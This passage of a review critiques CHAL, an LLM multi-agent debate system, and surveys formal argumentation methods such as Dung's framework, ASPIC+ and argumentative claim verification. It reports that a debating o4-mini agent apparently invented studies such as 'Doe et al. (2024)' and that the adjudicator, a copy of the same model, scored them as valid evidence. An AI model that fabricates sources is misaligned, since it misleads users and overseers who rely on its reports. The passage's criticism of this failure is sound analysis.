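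Giovannelli and Kent tested whether CHAL responded to its settings as they intended. That is a reasonable first test of new software, but it does not show that the software improves anyone's reasoning. They could also have run CHAL on forecasting questions and checked whether claims that gained strength proved right more often than those that lost it.

The evidence itself is a more serious problem. In one exchange, the Supernaturalist asked how the Empiricist could tell random brain activity from measurement noise. The Empiricist cited "Doe et al. (2024)" and described the study's statistical methods in detail. The adjudicator accepted this as the required empirical justification and gave the answer a logic score of 0.8.

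"Doe" is a conventional placeholder name, so o4-mini probably invented the study. Other debates cite "Doe et al. (2020)" and similar sources. The Empiricist added ten pieces of evidence during the debate to the belief that Giovannelli and Kent print in full. Three of the ten name a Doe as an author, and none gives a title or journal. Some of the ten support the new claims, which Giovannelli and Kent consider better grounded than the old ones.

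CHAL does not appear to retrieve or verify sources. The paper's procedure has no such step, and GdKent's public description of the software, *CHAL*, lists only the same six stages: briefing, opening positions, challenges, rebuttals, rulings and revisions. An opponent can question a source, as when one agent in a debate on rights for AI criticized the other for relying on unpublished reports. But the opponent and the adjudicator are copies of the same model and have no access to the cited sources.

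This undermines the claim that the belief graphs are auditable. A reader can trace how a piece of evidence affects the thesis, but cannot trust a strength of 0.77 for a study that may not exist. A program could search for each cited work before the debate continued and retract the evidence if it couldn't find the source. CHAL's weakest-support rule would also need to change, or claims could keep their strength after losing that evidence.

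Giovannelli and Kent acknowledge several other limitations. CHAL supports only adversarial debate, though they plan to add a collaborative version. A five-round debate between two agents cost about $2, and the number of exchanges grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. Smaller models may fail to produce belief graphs in the required format. The philosophical standpoints and standards of judgment are only an initial selection.

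### Letting formal rules decide which arguments survive

CHAL computes how a ruling affects a belief, but a language model makes the ruling. Formal argumentation replaces this judgment with fixed rules. Phan Minh Dung's 1995 framework takes as input a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which others. A cautious version of the procedure works as follows.

1. Accept every argument that no other argument attacks.
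2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeat until nothing changes.

Suppose one agent argues that a genetic technique is safe because a study found no harm (argument A). Another attacks A by arguing that the scientists have withdrawn the study (argument B). Nothing attacks B, so the procedure accepts B and rejects A, no matter how many agents repeat A or how fluently they word it. If an agent then attacks B by arguing that the scientists withdrew a different study (argument C), and nothing attacks C, the procedure accepts C, rejects B and restores A.

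The rules give reliable conclusions only if their input is accurate. Applying them cannot reveal that the scientists withdrew the study or show whether B is true. Dung's framework also leaves out the content and strength of the arguments.

ASPIC+, a later system, builds the arguments from explicit rules. *Complexity Results and Algorithms for Preferential Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+* explains that the system combines a knowledge base with strict rules, which are deductively valid, and defeasible rules, which support a conclusion only presumptively. It also takes preferences as input. One way to use ASPIC+ is to construct all the arguments and then apply a framework like Dung's. CHAL borrows its three types of attack from ASPIC+ but uses a different method to decide which arguments succeed.

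Formal systems can also check whether a conclusion is settled, meaning that no new information could change its status. *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ Under Incomplete Information* studies this problem, motivated by criminal investigations at the Netherlands Police. For one version of ASPIC+, the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly. The paper's algorithms are exact, whereas a language model may be wrong when it says that no objection remains.

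Language models could supply the rules and arguments that these systems need. *LLM-ASPIC+* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2025) pairs a single model with ASPIC+ for defeasible reasoning. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (Ishay and Lee, 2026) uses a different formal language. The model translates a problem into a program, a solver computes what follows from it, and the solver's feedback helps the model correct the program.

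A solver can expose a faulty program, but it can miss some faulty translations. In the puzzle about the liger and the goat, one rule applies only if the songbird does not hug the liger. A program could express this condition as "the songbird is known not to hug the liger" or as "nothing indicates that the songbird hugs the liger". The first version gives the right answer, that the liger suspects the goat, while the second gives the opposite. Both programs are valid, so the solver would not reject either.

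*ArgGYM* (2026) is a benchmark for defeasible reasoning that uses a formal engine to verify answers. Agents could debate how to translate each problem into formal language and leave the inference to the solver. Researchers could then measure whether the debate made the final answer more accurate.

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, apply formal argumentation to ordinary factual claims. A language model writes arguments for and against a claim and gives each a score from 0 to 1. A fixed rule then calculates the strength of the claim. If the combined support exceeds the combined attack by d, a claim with starting score b ends with

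b + (1 − b)d.

If the attack is stronger by d, the result is b − bd. The system labels the claim true if the final score is above 0.5.

One example is the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works. The model gave 0.85 to the supporting argument, that his works had been controversial, and 0.70 to the opposing argument, that precise records were unavailable, a difference of 0.15. The reported result of 0.75 implies a starting score of about 0.71, since 0.71 + 0.29 × 0.15 = 0.75. The system answered "true", while the same model answered "false" when asked directly or told to reason step by step.

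A user can contest the result by changing an argument or its score. If the user knew that the controversy had nothing to do with Spain and lowered the supporting argument's score to 0.20, the attack would be stronger than the support by 0.50. The final score would be about 0.36, and the answer would change to "false". Objecting to an answer in an ordinary conversation with a chatbot doesn't have such a predictable effect.

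Freedman and colleagues compared this method with two kinds of direct prompting and with step-by-step reasoning, on claims from three sets of questions with known answers. Accuracy was comparable. The formal calculation made the final decision easier to inspect, but it does not explain why the language model wrote those arguments or chose those scores.

The rule also treats similar arguments as independent. It subtracts each supporting score from 1, multiplies the results, and subtracts that product from 1. Five versions of a weak argument, each scored 0.3, therefore have a combined strength of 1 − 0.7⁵, or 0.83. If all five depend on the same mistaken report, the system makes the same error as a vote that counts them separately.

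Researchers have since extended these methods. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues use the formal rules to train models to write and score arguments, and allow "uncertain" as a verdict. *Belief Engine* extracts arguments from discussions between agents and updates each agent's position with a log-odds rule. Users can set how readily an agent accepts evidence and how firmly it holds to its initial view, and can trace each change in position to the evidence behind it. Both designs make more of the process explicit than ordinary text debate does.

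No formal rule can remove a conflict of values. Suppose one argument supports genetic modification because it prevents disease, and another opposes it because future people cannot consent. If each attacks the other, the cautious procedure accepts neither. Other procedures produce more than one acceptable set of conclusions. *MultiLogicNMR(er)* (Xiu and Liu, 2025) distinguishes skeptical reasoning, which accepts only the conclusions found in every set, from credulous reasoning, which accepts any conclusion found in at least one.

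ASPIC+ can resolve the conflict between the two arguments if someone specifies a preference between preventing disease and consent. CHAL resolves it in a similar way when a user selects the adjudicator's ethical standard. With a formal system, the user can at least reverse the preference while keeping every argument the same, and see which conclusions change.
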